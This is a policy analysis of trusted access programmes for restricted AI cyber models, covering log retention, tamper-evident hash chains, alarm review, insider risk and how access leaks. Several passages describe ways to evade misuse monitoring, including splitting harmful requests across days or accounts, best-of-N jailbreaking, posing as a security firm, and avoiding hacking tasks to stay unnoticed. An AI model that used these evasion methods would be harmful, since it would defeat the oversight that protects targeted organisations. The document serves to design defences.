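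Sending alerts to the customer works well when an outsider has stolen an employee's password, because the employer wants to know and can quickly ask the employee what happened. It works badly if the people who receive the alerts are the ones misusing the model, or if nobody reads them. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, the customer now has to staff the alert queue. This is routine for a large bank, but a five-person testing firm may have nobody independent to do it. A regulator should ask Anthropic what it learns if a customer ignores a serious alert, and when it would step in.

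### Encrypted escrow and legal holds

Another compromise is encrypted escrow, in which someone stores the full record but cannot open it alone. For example, the developer could encrypt each exchange, split the key between the customer and an independent auditor, and keep the encrypted record for three years. Reading the record would require both the customer and the auditor. If the customer refused to hand over its part of the key, a court could order it to do so.

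OpenAI's arrangements have some of these features, since it is developing an option to store content under keys that the customer controls. Unlike in full escrow, no independent party holds a key, so a customer could hide misuse by refusing to open the record or by destroying its key. Automated monitoring also has to decrypt the text to read it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* rightly distinguishes a promise that employees cannot see the data from a promise that the company's systems cannot see it, and notes that neither company had published an independent audit of its design.

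The simplest compromise is to delete records after a short period unless they are under a legal hold, an instruction to keep particular records because an investigation or court case may need them. Anthropic's 30-day rule works roughly like this. The company deletes most exchanges after a month but can keep flagged content for up to two years under its general policy.

A legal hold can preserve only records that still exist. In the *New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI, a court ordered the company in 2025 to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted. OpenAI said that the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because it had never kept their data. Governments do ask for records that exist, and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page reports 146 such requests for the content of users' data in the first half of 2026. Those requests concern all of OpenAI's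 users and go through legal process, so they are no substitute for routine inspection of a trusted access programme.

For permissive variants, a sensible arrangement would be to split the record between the developer and the customer. The developer could keep the names, times, model versions and classifier decisions for three years, since these reveal much less about a hospital's weaknesses than the full text does. The customer could keep the full text for 90 days, or longer under a legal hold. That would leave time to investigate most incidents without storing every customer's weaknesses in one place.

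### Making a log tamper-evident

An inspector also needs to know that nobody has changed the log. Anthropic records each time a reviewer opens a customer's retained conversation, and its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* calls this record a "tamper-proof log" that reviewers cannot suppress or modify. But an outsider also has to consider whether the company itself could rewrite the log, for example after an embarrassing incident.

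The standard protection uses a hash, a short code that software calculates from a piece of data. The same data always produces the same hash, and changing even one letter produces a different one. In a hash chain, the software calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry therefore changes every later hash.

In a toy version, the software turns the text of each entry into a three-digit number. To get the entry's hash, it multiplies the previous hash by 31, adds the entry's number and keeps the last three digits. The first entry has no previous hash, so the software uses zero.

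| Entry | What it records | Number for the text | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An approved user asks the model to test a bank's server | 412 | 0 × 31 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| 2 | The model breaks into the server | 275 | 412 × 31 + 275 = 13,047 | 047 |
| 3 | A reviewer marks the attack as authorised | 638 | 47 × 31 + 638 = 2,095 | 095 |

The developer sends the latest hash, 095, to a third party such as an auditor, who records when it arrived. The auditor learns nothing about the bank from those three digits.

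Suppose someone at the developer rewrites entry 2 to say that the model attacked a practice server, and the number for the new text is 519. The second hash becomes 291, because 412 × 31 + 519 = 13,291. The third becomes 659, because 291 × 31 + 638 = 9,659. An inspector who saw only the altered log would find nothing wrong, because its hashes are consistent with its entries. The auditor would detect the change, because the log now ends in 659 and the auditor holds 095. The auditor would also detect the deletion of entry 2, because the log would then end in 410.

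If there were only a thousand possible hashes, a forger could easily find a false entry that produced the right digits. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which has so many possible results that finding a match is impractical with any known method.

The same technique makes a customer-held log easier to trust. The developer can put a hash of each request and answer into its chain while the customer keeps the text. If the customer later edits the text, it will no longer match the hash. The developer can also delete its own copies after 30 days without breaking the chain, because the chain needs only the hashes. The software should mix a long random number into each hash and store that number with the text. Otherwise, someone could guess a short request by hashing likely wordings until one matched.

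### What a hash chain cannot prove

Above all, a hash chain cannot prove that the log was complete to begin with. If the developer's software never wrote an entry for the attack on the bank, the other entries would still form a valid chain, and the auditor's hash would match it.

The chain cannot prove that its entries are true either. If a colleague borrowed the approved user's security key, the chain would preserve the wrong name. The reviewer in entry 3 might have marked the attack as authorised without checking. The developer can also rewrite anything it has added since it last sent a hash to the auditor, so if it sends one every hour, up to an hour of entries could be changed.

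To look for missing entries, an inspector has to compare the log with something the logging software does not control. Billing records are a good start, since a customer who paid for 40,000 requests should have about 40,000 entries. The bank's network records would show an intrusion even if the developer's log did not. The developer can also give every request a serial number before it reaches the model, so that a lost entry leaves a gap. An inspector can send test requests and check that they appear. A developer could defeat any one of these checks, but to defeat them all it would have to falsify several separate systems consistently.

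### Why most alarms are false

A complete and accurate log is useful only if someone can find the misuse in it. Harmful cases are rare, as they are among applicants, so misuse is harder to find than a good classifier's accuracy suggests. The following figures are invented to illustrate the problem.

Suppose a model receives a million requests a day and five of them are harmful. A classifier catches four of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

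| Requests in one day | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 5 | 4 |
| Harmless | 999,995 | About 1,000 |

The 4 true alarms come with about 1,000 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 250 is genuine. At five minutes each, the day's alarms would take about 84 hours to review, which is full-time work for more than ten people. Reviewers who see hundreds of false alarms in a row are also likely to dismiss a real one.

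Even if the classifier raised a tenth as many false alarms and still caught the same four requests, 100 false alarms would remain. The problem is probably worse in a trusted access programme for security work, because honest testers spend all day writing requests that look like attacks.

### Reviewing accounts instead of single requests

Reviewers can do much better by looking for accounts that raise several alarms. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that make 100 requests each, and all five harmful ones come from the same account. If false alarms fall at random, about 950 accounts will have at least one that day, but only one or two will have three or more. A reviewer who examines every account with at least three alarms will find only two or three, including the attacker's.

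Some accounts raise more false alarms than others. A professional tester may raise 20 a day while doing exactly the work that the developer approved. The reviewer therefore has to compare each account's activity with its stated purpose and past behaviour. Even three alarms from a hospital administrator who has never asked about hacking deserve a telephone call.

An attacker can also spread the five harmful requests over 30 days. In that time, each honest account in the example would average three false alarms, and about 3,500 accounts would have four or more, so the attacker would not stand out in a simple count. To find them, the monitoring has to link requests by their content, for instance by detecting that questions about a weakness, remote access and security alarms all concern the same company. This is the strongest technical reason for keeping the text of requests for a while, wherever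 it is stored.

Spreading the requests over five accounts would also evade a count of alarms, since each account would have at most one. Vetting makes this harder, because every account needs a verified person or organisation behind it. The monitoring can also link accounts that share a device, a payment method or a target. Attackers who steal accounts avoid verification, and Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has seen involved login details stolen from business customers. A sudden change in how the account is used may then be the only warning.

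### What the published cases show

The best-known case of divided work is a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. According to the company, a group it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to target about 30 organisations and succeeded against a few. The group broke the campaign into small technical tasks that looked harmless separately, and told Claude that it was working for a legitimate security company. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September and spent about ten days investigating, closing accounts as it identified them.

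The campaign supports both vetting and monitoring. Anyone can claim in a chat window to work for a security company, but it is harder to support that claim with accreditation and client references. However, the individual tasks would have looked much the same if an approved firm had requested them, so only the wider pattern could have revealed a firm that had turned to crime. The 2026 operation against roughly 50 organisations suggests that attackers have since automated more of the division of labour, with agents assigning tasks to each other.

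A check on single requests can also miss repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a blocked request, hoping one gets through. The classifier may label the successful version harmless, but hundreds of near-copies from one account are easy to spot if the system logs them.

These cases show that monitoring across requests can catch serious misuse, but not how often it does, because a company can report only the operations it found. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gave a detection rate or a false-alarm rate when it announced its new monitoring system, and *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* notes that neither had disclosed its specific criteria for calling activity unsafe.

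A regulator could get better evidence by having independent testers run simulated campaigns through approved accounts. The campaigns would have harmless targets, and the testers would divide the work across days and users. The developer would then report how many campaigns it noticed, how long it took to notice each one, and how many honest users' accounts it investigated during the test.

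## Guarding against insiders

Insider risk is the risk that someone with legitimate access misuses it or passes it on. Monitoring can catch someone using a stolen account because the pattern of activity on the account changes. An insider is harder to catch because they have a genuine account, a plausible reason to use it and often some idea of what sets off an alarm.

### Who the insiders are

Four groups of people have legitimate access to some part of a trusted access programme.

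| Insider | What they could take or misuse |
|---|---|
| Staff of an approved organisation | They could attack a system under cover of approved work, sell the model's answers or lend someone their account |
| Staff of the developer | They could copy the weights, remove an account's filters, approve a false customer, read customers' stored exchanges or alter the logs |
| Staff of the developer's contractors | At a verification company they could misuse identity documents or wave an applicant through, and at a cloud company they might reach stored data |
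| Officials given early access | They could use a model that even trusted partners do not have yet, or leak the software flaws it finds |

The few people who can reach a model's weights need the strictest checks, because a developer can close the account of a dishonest tester at an approved firm but can't take back weights that an employee has copied. Contractors are easy to overlook because another company hires and supervises them, and one was involved in an April 2026 leak of restricted access.

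### The anthrax letters

Bruce Ivins was a senior microbiologist at the Army's infectious-disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and had worked with anthrax there since 1980. The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) sets out the government's case that he alone sent the 2001 anthrax letters.

The investigation led to a flask labelled RMR-1029, which held a large batch of highly purified spores. Ivins had prepared the batch in 1997 and was its sole custodian. The FBI collected 1,070 samples of the same strain from laboratories in the United States and abroad, and tested them for four genetic mutations found in the spores from the letters. Only eight samples had all four, and investigators traced all eight to Ivins's flask.

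They then looked at who had been near it. Door records showed how long Ivins had spent in the secure laboratory at night and at weekends during 2001:

| Period in 2001 | Time in the laboratory outside normal hours |
|---|---|
| January to July, in total | 8 hours 48 minutes |
| August | 11 hours 15 minutes |
| September | 31 hours 28 minutes |
| October | 16 hours 13 minutes |
| November | 6 hours 20 minutes |
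| December | 3 hours 4 minutes |

He was there alone on each of the three nights before the sender could have posted the first letters, and on eight consecutive nights before the second mailing. His notebooks recorded some checks on laboratory mice, which explained only a little of this time. He told investigators he went there to escape a difficult home life.

The laboratory's controls recorded much of this without stopping it. Investigators could reconstruct his movements from the door records years later, but such records help prevent an attack only if someone reviews them in time. Ivins kept the stock record himself, and it was less reliable. Investigators found 14 withdrawals from the flask that he had not entered and about 220 millilitres that they could not account for. Early in the investigation, before he became a suspect, he also advised the FBI on the spores and helped examine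 the evidence.

The Army withdrew his access to the strain in November 2007, after the FBI searched his house, and suspended his access to all laboratories the following March. He died of an overdose in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment, so the case against him never went to trial.

### How far the evidence goes

The genetic tests pointed to a flask but could not identify the person who used it. To identify that person, the Department of Justice relied on circumstantial evidence, including Ivins's late nights, his skill at purifying spores and the working hours of the 13 other people who could enter the laboratory in those weeks.

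Even the link to the flask is less certain than investigators claimed. A committee of scientists reviewed the FBI's work and concluded that the scientific evidence could not settle where the spores came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011). Good Morning America reported that the committee found the spores "consistent with" the flask, but that someone would have had to grow more spores from it and that the data did not rule out other sources. GAO's *Anthrax* (2014) later found that the genetic tests were generally valid, but that the FBI had no common standard for developing them. The FBI replied that it had never relied on the science alone, according to PBS's *New Report Casts Doubt on FBI Anthrax Investigation*.

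The case against Ivins is strong but unproven, and many of his former co-workers have debated whether he could have done it. The Army's handling of him matters whether or not he was guilty, because it left a man with a record of homicidal threats in charge of anthrax.

### The warning signs

In 2009 a federal judge authorised a panel of mostly psychiatrists to study Ivins's mental health and what others could learn from it. Its 2011 report, which CBS News' *Panel* describes, found that he had a long history of mental illness when the Army institute hired him. The panel thought that if screeners had known about this history, it would have kept him from holding a security clearance and therefore from having access to anthrax.

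Ivins left his psychiatric history off his annual medical forms. But he named a psychiatrist on his disclosure forms and signed several waivers giving investigators access to his records. The investigators never interviewed her or read the records. In his last months at the institute, colleagues saw him deteriorate and noticed a black eye from a drunken fall, but many reported nothing. *Final Report on Independent Amerithrax Review* (Reynolds, 2011) concluded that only his involuntary commitment for treatment had prevented a mass shooting.

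The panel's chairman had advised the FBI on the investigation, so its work was not wholly independent. The Hospitalist's *Use of Psychological Profile to Infer Ivins's Guilt Is Problematic* objected to treating a psychological portrait as evidence of guilt. That is a fair objection, but it doesn't affect the findings about records that went unread and colleagues who stayed silent. The panel also did not offer a way to spot the next attacker. Virtual Biosecurity Center's *Amerithrax* (2012) notes that none of the panel's members believed a typical profile of a bioterrorist exists.

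Passing a background check can mean little. The Army granted Ivins a security clearance in September 2004, three years after the anthrax letters. He also kept his access for several years after the FBI check on laboratory workers became compulsory, so he presumably passed that too. A more thorough investigator might have stopped him, since the information was available. But most background checks rely on official records, which may contain no warning signs until after the harm is done.

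### Controls that continue after approval

Suitability monitoring means continuing to check whether someone should have access, as employers must for people who work with the most dangerous select agents. It is most useful to compare people's behaviour with their own past, because thirty-one hours of night work in a month may be normal for one scientist but was extraordinary for Ivins. In a trusted access programme, a manager could read a random sample of each user's sessions every month and ask about anything that does not fit the work. The Defense Science Board's *Department of Defense Biological Safety and Security Program* (2009), a report by advisers to the Pentagon, proposed much the same for laboratory video. It also noted that many laboratories kept their recordings for only 30 to 45 days, although an investigator might need them months or years later. AI developers who delete exchanges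 after 30 days have the same problem.

Peer reporting relies on colleagues to speak up about worrying behaviour, including signs that no log contains, such as drinking, threats or sudden money troubles. Staff need to know what to report and to whom, particularly when they are worried about their boss. They may also accuse the wrong person. Early in the anthrax investigation, many people told the FBI that they suspected Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the same institute. Investigators eventually cleared him because he had never had access to the rooms where Ivins kept the flask. A report should therefore start a confidential inquiry, during which the employer can pause the person's access without treating them as guilty.

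Two-person approval means that nobody can take a dangerous step alone. Laboratories usually apply it by requiring two people to be present, but the Defense Science Board doubted that this was worth the cost. A second scientist cannot watch all day, and a thief can tell when the other person isn't looking. The Board preferred video with regular spot checks. The anthrax investigation gives some evidence in favor of the two-person rule. A commercial laboratory in the Midwest also held spores from Ivins's flask, and investigators could rule out its staff partly because nobody there ever worked alone.

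The two-person rule suits software better, because the second person has to approve one action instead of watching a whole shift. A developer could set its systems to block anyone from copying weights, removing an account's filters or giving a customer access to a permissive variant until a second person approves. Two colleagues could still conspire, and a busy approver may approve requests without reading them. An auditor can test for careless approval by submitting a few requests that nobody should accept.

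Least privilege means giving people only the access their job requires. A developer's billing staff do not need to read customers' requests, and an employee who can change an account's filters should not also be able to edit the record of the change. Ivins had both the flask and the only record of what left it. Technical staff need particular attention. The Defense Science Board warned that someone who maintained a laboratory's entry system might be able to alter its logs and hide a person's movements. Sending hashes of the log to an outside auditor would expose such a change.

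Access can also expire when the job that justified it ends. A firm with a two-week contract to test a bank could have the permissive variant for only those two weeks. Expiry dates help more when someone forgets to revoke access than when an insider is malicious, because a determined insider can act within those two weeks.

When people leave, their employer has to find every route they had into the model. Closing a work account may not cancel a software key the person created or end a task an AI agent is still running for them. A developer can look for leftover keys by comparing its active keys with the customer's current staff list, and an inspector can measure how long the removal took. When someone leaves for misconduct, other employers may also need to know. In 2009 the Defense Science Board knew of no requirement for a laboratory to tell any central body when it permanently removed someone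 from its reliability programme, so that person could start again elsewhere. AI developers could share a short list of people removed for proven misuse, provided those people could challenge the decision.

### Whether reliability schemes work

A personnel reliability programme combines many of these checks on people, often with medical examinations, drug tests, credit checks and psychological assessment. The US military has used such programmes for decades to decide who may handle nuclear weapons. After the Ivins case, the government considered one for every select-agent laboratory.

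*Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009), a report by the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended against a national personnel reliability programme. The board found little evidence that extra assessments could identify a dangerous insider. Psychological tests can detect major mental illness, but the board thought it extremely difficult, if not impossible, for them to reveal malicious intent. Credit checks were no more useful, since a graduate student may be deep in debt and perfectly trustworthy. The board also feared that a national programme would drive out good scientists and isolate those who remained, which might even increase the risk.

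The board preferred attentive managers, close-knit teams and a habit of reporting concerns. Its evidence for these was also thin, mainly repeated recommendations from the people it consulted. No one had briefed the board on how personnel checks had worked in the Ivins case. A separate federal working group instead recommended more frequent screening, random drug tests and closer monitoring of researchers' health, according to Rutgers NJMS, a medical school.

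Removal figures from the nuclear programme do not show how much thorough investigation helps. In one year, managers removed 310 of 16,498 people, or just under 2%. The Defense Science Board noted that 140 of them held the most sensitive posts, which require the most thorough investigation, and 170 held other posts. It suggested that the costlier investigation might add little. But it divided both figures by the whole workforce, and without the number of people in each kind of post, we cannot tell which group had the higher removal rate. Removal rates also omit the most important group, the dangerous people whom the programme failed to notice.

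Insider attacks are so rare that a scheme could run for decades without anyone learning whether it prevents them. Regulators should therefore be wary of a developer that offers a low failure rate as proof that its staff are trustworthy. They can learn more by testing whether individual controls work, for example by checking how quickly managers follow up on reported concerns.

Reliability schemes may also deter people from seeking help. An engineer who thinks they could lose their job for seeing a psychiatrist has a reason to avoid treatment or hide it. The panel on Ivins recommended that people seeking a clearance sign waivers for their medical records. Ivins had signed such waivers, and they would have helped if anyone had used them. But a general rule requiring waivers could also lead people to avoid doctors.

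The Defense Science Board thought the conflict avoidable. It reported that for 50 years the nuclear programme had temporarily suspended people without stigma, and that the NSA combined very intrusive monitoring with an extremely effective employee assistance programme. It gave no figures for either claim, but the approach is sensible. The NSABB expected most worrying behaviour to be temporary and caused by events such as bereavement or divorce. An employer can switch off a tester's access to a permissive model for a month, give them other work at the same pay and then restore the access. The developer needs to know only that the access is off, and doesn't need to see anyone's medical records.

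### Insider cases at AI companies

The best-documented case at an AI developer is that of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the chips and software that Google uses to train AI. According to the Justice Department, he copied material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. Prosecutors also alleged that a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building while Ding was in China, so that badge records would show him at work.

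Other accusations rest on one side's account. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he took confidential files about its Grok models around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI.

Both cases concern trade secrets rather than stolen weights or the misuse of a restricted model. They are still relevant because someone who can take design documents out of a company may be able to take other things too. Weights are harder to steal because the files are large and a developer can limit how much data leaves its systems. But passwords, customers' lists of flaws and instructions for bypassing a filter are small enough to fit in a note.

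Security standards now address insiders, but mostly without much force. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers may choose to sign, asks for background checks on employees and contractors who could reach a model's weights, and for training in how to recognise and report insider threats. A California law of the same year requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from people inside and outside the company, which is a weaker duty than meeting a standard. Anthropic introduced two-person authorisation for access to weights when it tightened its security in May 2025, but its policy at the time did not require this level of security to withstand sophisticated insiders.

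Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven sets of security rules in US industries, including nuclear power and chemicals, in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study from the research institute RAND. They expected self-regulation to produce uneven security, and thought that standards set by Congress, with inspections and whistleblower protection, would achieve the most but cost industry the most. A more modest option in the study is to give AI developers wider access to the government's personnel vetting. That would help against suspected foreign agents, but developers would learn little from it about an employee who turns against the company two years later.

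### Officials with early access

When a developer submits a covered frontier model to the US government, officials become insiders too. They get up to 30 days of early access, when few defenders have been able to use the model. An official could search for flaws in a system of their choosing, tell a favoured company what the model can do, or sell the model's findings.

The White House order of June 2026 makes the government's access subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection", and to limits on use and disclosure. It gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework that would contain these terms.

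The order does not explain what "appropriate" means. It sets no limit on how many officials may use a model, requires no log of what they do with it and names nobody to investigate misuse. It also creates no legal rights against the government or its staff, so a developer could not sue under the order if an official broke the terms. A presidential memo, also from June, tells agencies to guard frontier models and data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*). That overlaps with guarding against insiders, since a foreign service may recruit an official, but it does not cover an official who acts alone.

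Many of the officials involved will have security clearances, but so did Ivins. Edward Snowden also had one when, as a contractor, he took a large collection of secret files from the NSA, the agency whose director decides which models the order covers. Four years earlier, the Defense Science Board had praised the NSA's monitoring of its staff.

Developers can reduce the risk by choosing how they provide access. The order covers access to the model and does not mention its weights, so a hosted account could be enough. The developer could then limit access to named officials, record what they do and close the accounts on the thirtieth day. The NSA may have good reason to refuse hosted access, because requests about secret software flaws would pass through a private company's servers. If it ran the model on its own classified network, it would need a copy of the weights, and the developer could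 neither see how officials used them nor take them back.

In that case, somebody inside government but outside the testing team would have to hold the log and check it. The agency's inspector general, who investigates staff misconduct, would be a reasonable choice. The developer could receive a short statement of how many people had access, whether the inspector general found any misuse, and when the agency destroyed its copy, without learning what the officials tested.

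## How restricted access leaks

A trusted access programme leaks when a restricted capability reaches people nobody approved. Insiders cause only some of this leakage. An honest user may lose a password, or a rival company may copy a model by asking it millions of questions. The developer's options afterwards depend mostly on what has leaked.

### What can escape, and what the developer can take back

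| What escapes | How it happens | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of an account | Someone steals, borrows or buys an approved user's access | Mostly. It can close the account but cannot recall the answers |
| The capability, through a public model | A jailbreak gets a generally available model to do what only approved users should be able to do | Partly. It can block the technique or withdraw the model once it knows |
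| The model's skill | Another company trains its own model on a large number of answers | No. It can only prevent further copying |
| The model's products | Someone obtains a list of unpatched flaws or a working attack | Not directly. Repairing the flaws makes the list useless |
| The weights | Someone copies the file | No |

Vetting doesn't prevent jailbreaks of public models, which anyone can attempt without applying for access. One such model is Anthropic's Fable, which has much the same ability as Mythos but more safeguards. A reported jailbreak led to the US government's directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

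Customers can reduce the damage from a leaked list of flaws by showing each flaw only to the people repairing it, and by repairing first the flaws that would help an intruder most. The list then becomes less useful to an intruder as repairs reach users.

A cap on outgoing data can make stealing a model's weights very slow. In a hypothetical case, the weights take up 2 terabytes and the model sends out a million answers a day at 5 kilobytes each, which uses 5 gigabytes. If the developer caps outgoing data at 10 gigabytes a day, a thief can take at most the other 5 gigabytes, so copying all the weights would take at least 400 days. The cap would not stop someone from physically stealing the storage drives.

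### The Mythos Preview incident

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. On 21 April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*, the group met in a private channel on the chat service Discord to gather intelligence on unreleased AI models. The group reportedly got in by combining a contractor's login with an informed guess about where the model was hosted.

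Anthropic confirmed much less than this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). *Unauthorized Users Accessed Claude Mythos, New Reports Suggest* (Alger, 2026) describes a similar confirmation to CBS News.

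Bloomberg's source said that one member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, that the group used Mythos regularly but not for hacking, and that it could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. The demonstration is good evidence that outsiders could use the model in April, but it cannot show what they had done with it over the previous two weeks. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*.

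The Next Web reported that the group's members described themselves as curious, while SiliconANGLE reported that they avoided hacking tasks so that nobody would detect them. Both may be true. If they were avoiding detection, they expected Anthropic to notice harmless requests less than dangerous ones, and they may have been right. A developer therefore has to watch for unfamiliar users as well as suspicious requests.

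When Jungco's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* was published, the investigation was still open, and its full scope and the vendor involved were unclear. Later evidence is consistent with the claim that the group did no hacking. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 and reports no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos models, though it includes only what Anthropic detected. An official reviewing the programme should ask for the investigation's findings, especially when the access began and ended, which models the group reached, and whether anyone at Anthropic had noticed before Bloomberg called.

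Anthropic has since tightened its rules for customers, notably with the 30-day retention rule it introduced in June. But the April access reportedly came through a company working for Anthropic, so the official should also ask which of these rules apply to contractors.

When the leak happened, Anthropic was suing the Defense Department for labelling it a supply-chain risk. The Next Web observed that the leak helped officials who argued that the company could not control access to its own tools.

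### Resold and stolen access

Anthropic does not sell Claude commercially in China, and a grey market supplies it there. Resellers open many accounts, often with false details, and forward their customers' requests through them. Anthropic can see the resellers' accounts but not the customers using them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

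Fraudulent access is much harder to get in a programme that checks every applicant, but the grey market already exploits routes that involve some vetting. When Anthropic strengthened its verification in February, it listed security research programmes, student accounts and start-up accounts as the routes that people most often exploited to open fraudulent accounts. Like trusted access, each of these routes offers something valuable to people who can present themselves as a certain kind of user.

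Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) linked resold access to real attacks on 24 November 2026. In NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, the agency described a rise since September in attacks that used AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its explanation that attackers were combining hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model.)

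The statement is good evidence that attackers buy resold access, but Martin gives no figures for how many do so and how many use open models instead. Nothing in the quoted statement suggests that resellers were offering restricted models. The NCSC wrote that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Attackers who can succeed against neglected systems with an ordinary model have little reason to pay for a permissive variant.

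Thieves also steal access directly from customers. Anthropic describes criminals, suspected by the company of belonging to the ShinyHunters extortion gang, who stole AI keys while breaking into companies. They used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. One of them had built a system that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched their code for passwords and keys that programmers had left there by mistake. All the hacking cases involved Anthropic's general models, and a stolen key to a permissive variant would be much more dangerous.

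### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers routinely do it with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A competitor can do it without permission by sending the developer's model huge numbers of questions on the skill it wants to copy and training its own model on the replies. The result is a separate model with its own weights, so the original developer cannot switch it off.

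In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

The campaigns have grown since then. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of running the largest yet between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic was describing attacks from seven Chinese laboratories, according to ThePrint. *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, published by Tom's Hardware, put the number of Alibaba queries at 151 million.

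The US government has made similar accusations. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names six firms and describes distillation as the core of their strategy for developing AI. Some of the detail looks careless. For example, the advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied by mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release it until late September.

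Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the matter, and it uses distillation to argue for limits on chip exports to China. In China's state-run Global Times, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said the technique is common across the industry. Anthropic agrees that it is common, but that does not answer the charge about fraudulent accounts. Google Threat Intelligence Group has also reported an increase in attempts to extract its models, which makes it less likely that Anthropic invented the problem.

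Trusted access programmes could leak if distillation can transfer a restricted skill to another model, and the evidence that it can is suggestive but mixed. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Yet Kimi K3 produced no full exploits in the British and American governments' joint test, possibly because Fable's safeguards blocked the answers that would have taught it how. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, copied the cyber capabilities of leading US models. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is strong at building exploits, but it is hard to tell from outside how much of that skill came from copying, since the company also did its own training.

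In October, Anthropic reported early evidence that new defences had cut the amount of reasoning text distillers extracted from Claude by around 90% to 99% (Reuters, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks*, 2026). The main change was to restrict access to this reasoning, the step-by-step working that a model produces before its answer. Distillers can still train on the final answers, and Anthropic can measure only the distillers it knows about. Even a 90% cut to a campaign of 151 million queries would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as in the three February campaigns combined.

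The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend giving suspected distillers subtly altered answers to make the copied data less useful. This would be a bad idea in a trusted access programme, because if the developer suspected the wrong account, a hospital could unknowingly receive a faulty repair for its software. Distillers also test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, according to the agencies' advisory. Suspending the account and calling the customer would be safer.

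### Why some account will almost certainly be compromised

Even if each user is very unlikely to lose control of an account, someone in a large programme probably will. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Mythos leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

Suppose a programme has 100 organisations with 50 users each, and each account has a 0.1% chance per year that someone misuses or steals it. The programme should then expect an average of five compromised accounts a year. If the accounts are independent, the chance that all 5,000 get through the year safely is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one compromise is about 99.3%.

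The next table shows how much safer each account would have to be to change this.

| Yearly chance for each account | Expected compromises a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5 | 99.3% |
| 0.05% | 2.5 | 91.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.5 | 39.3% |
| 0.002% | 0.1 | 9.5% |

Each account would have to be 50 times safer to bring the yearly chance of an incident below 10%. A developer is unlikely to achieve that with thousands of users at companies it does not control, and the number of users is growing. If each of the roughly 2,000 organisations that OpenAI has approved had 50 users, the original 0.1% risk per account would mean about 100 compromises a year.

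A single break-in at a customer or vendor can expose all the accounts there, so real accounts are not compromised independently. For the same average number of compromised accounts, this makes incidents rarer but larger. If accounts were always compromised 50 at a time, and each organisation had a 0.1% yearly chance of a break-in, the yearly chance of any incident would be only about 10%, but the thief would have 50 accounts.

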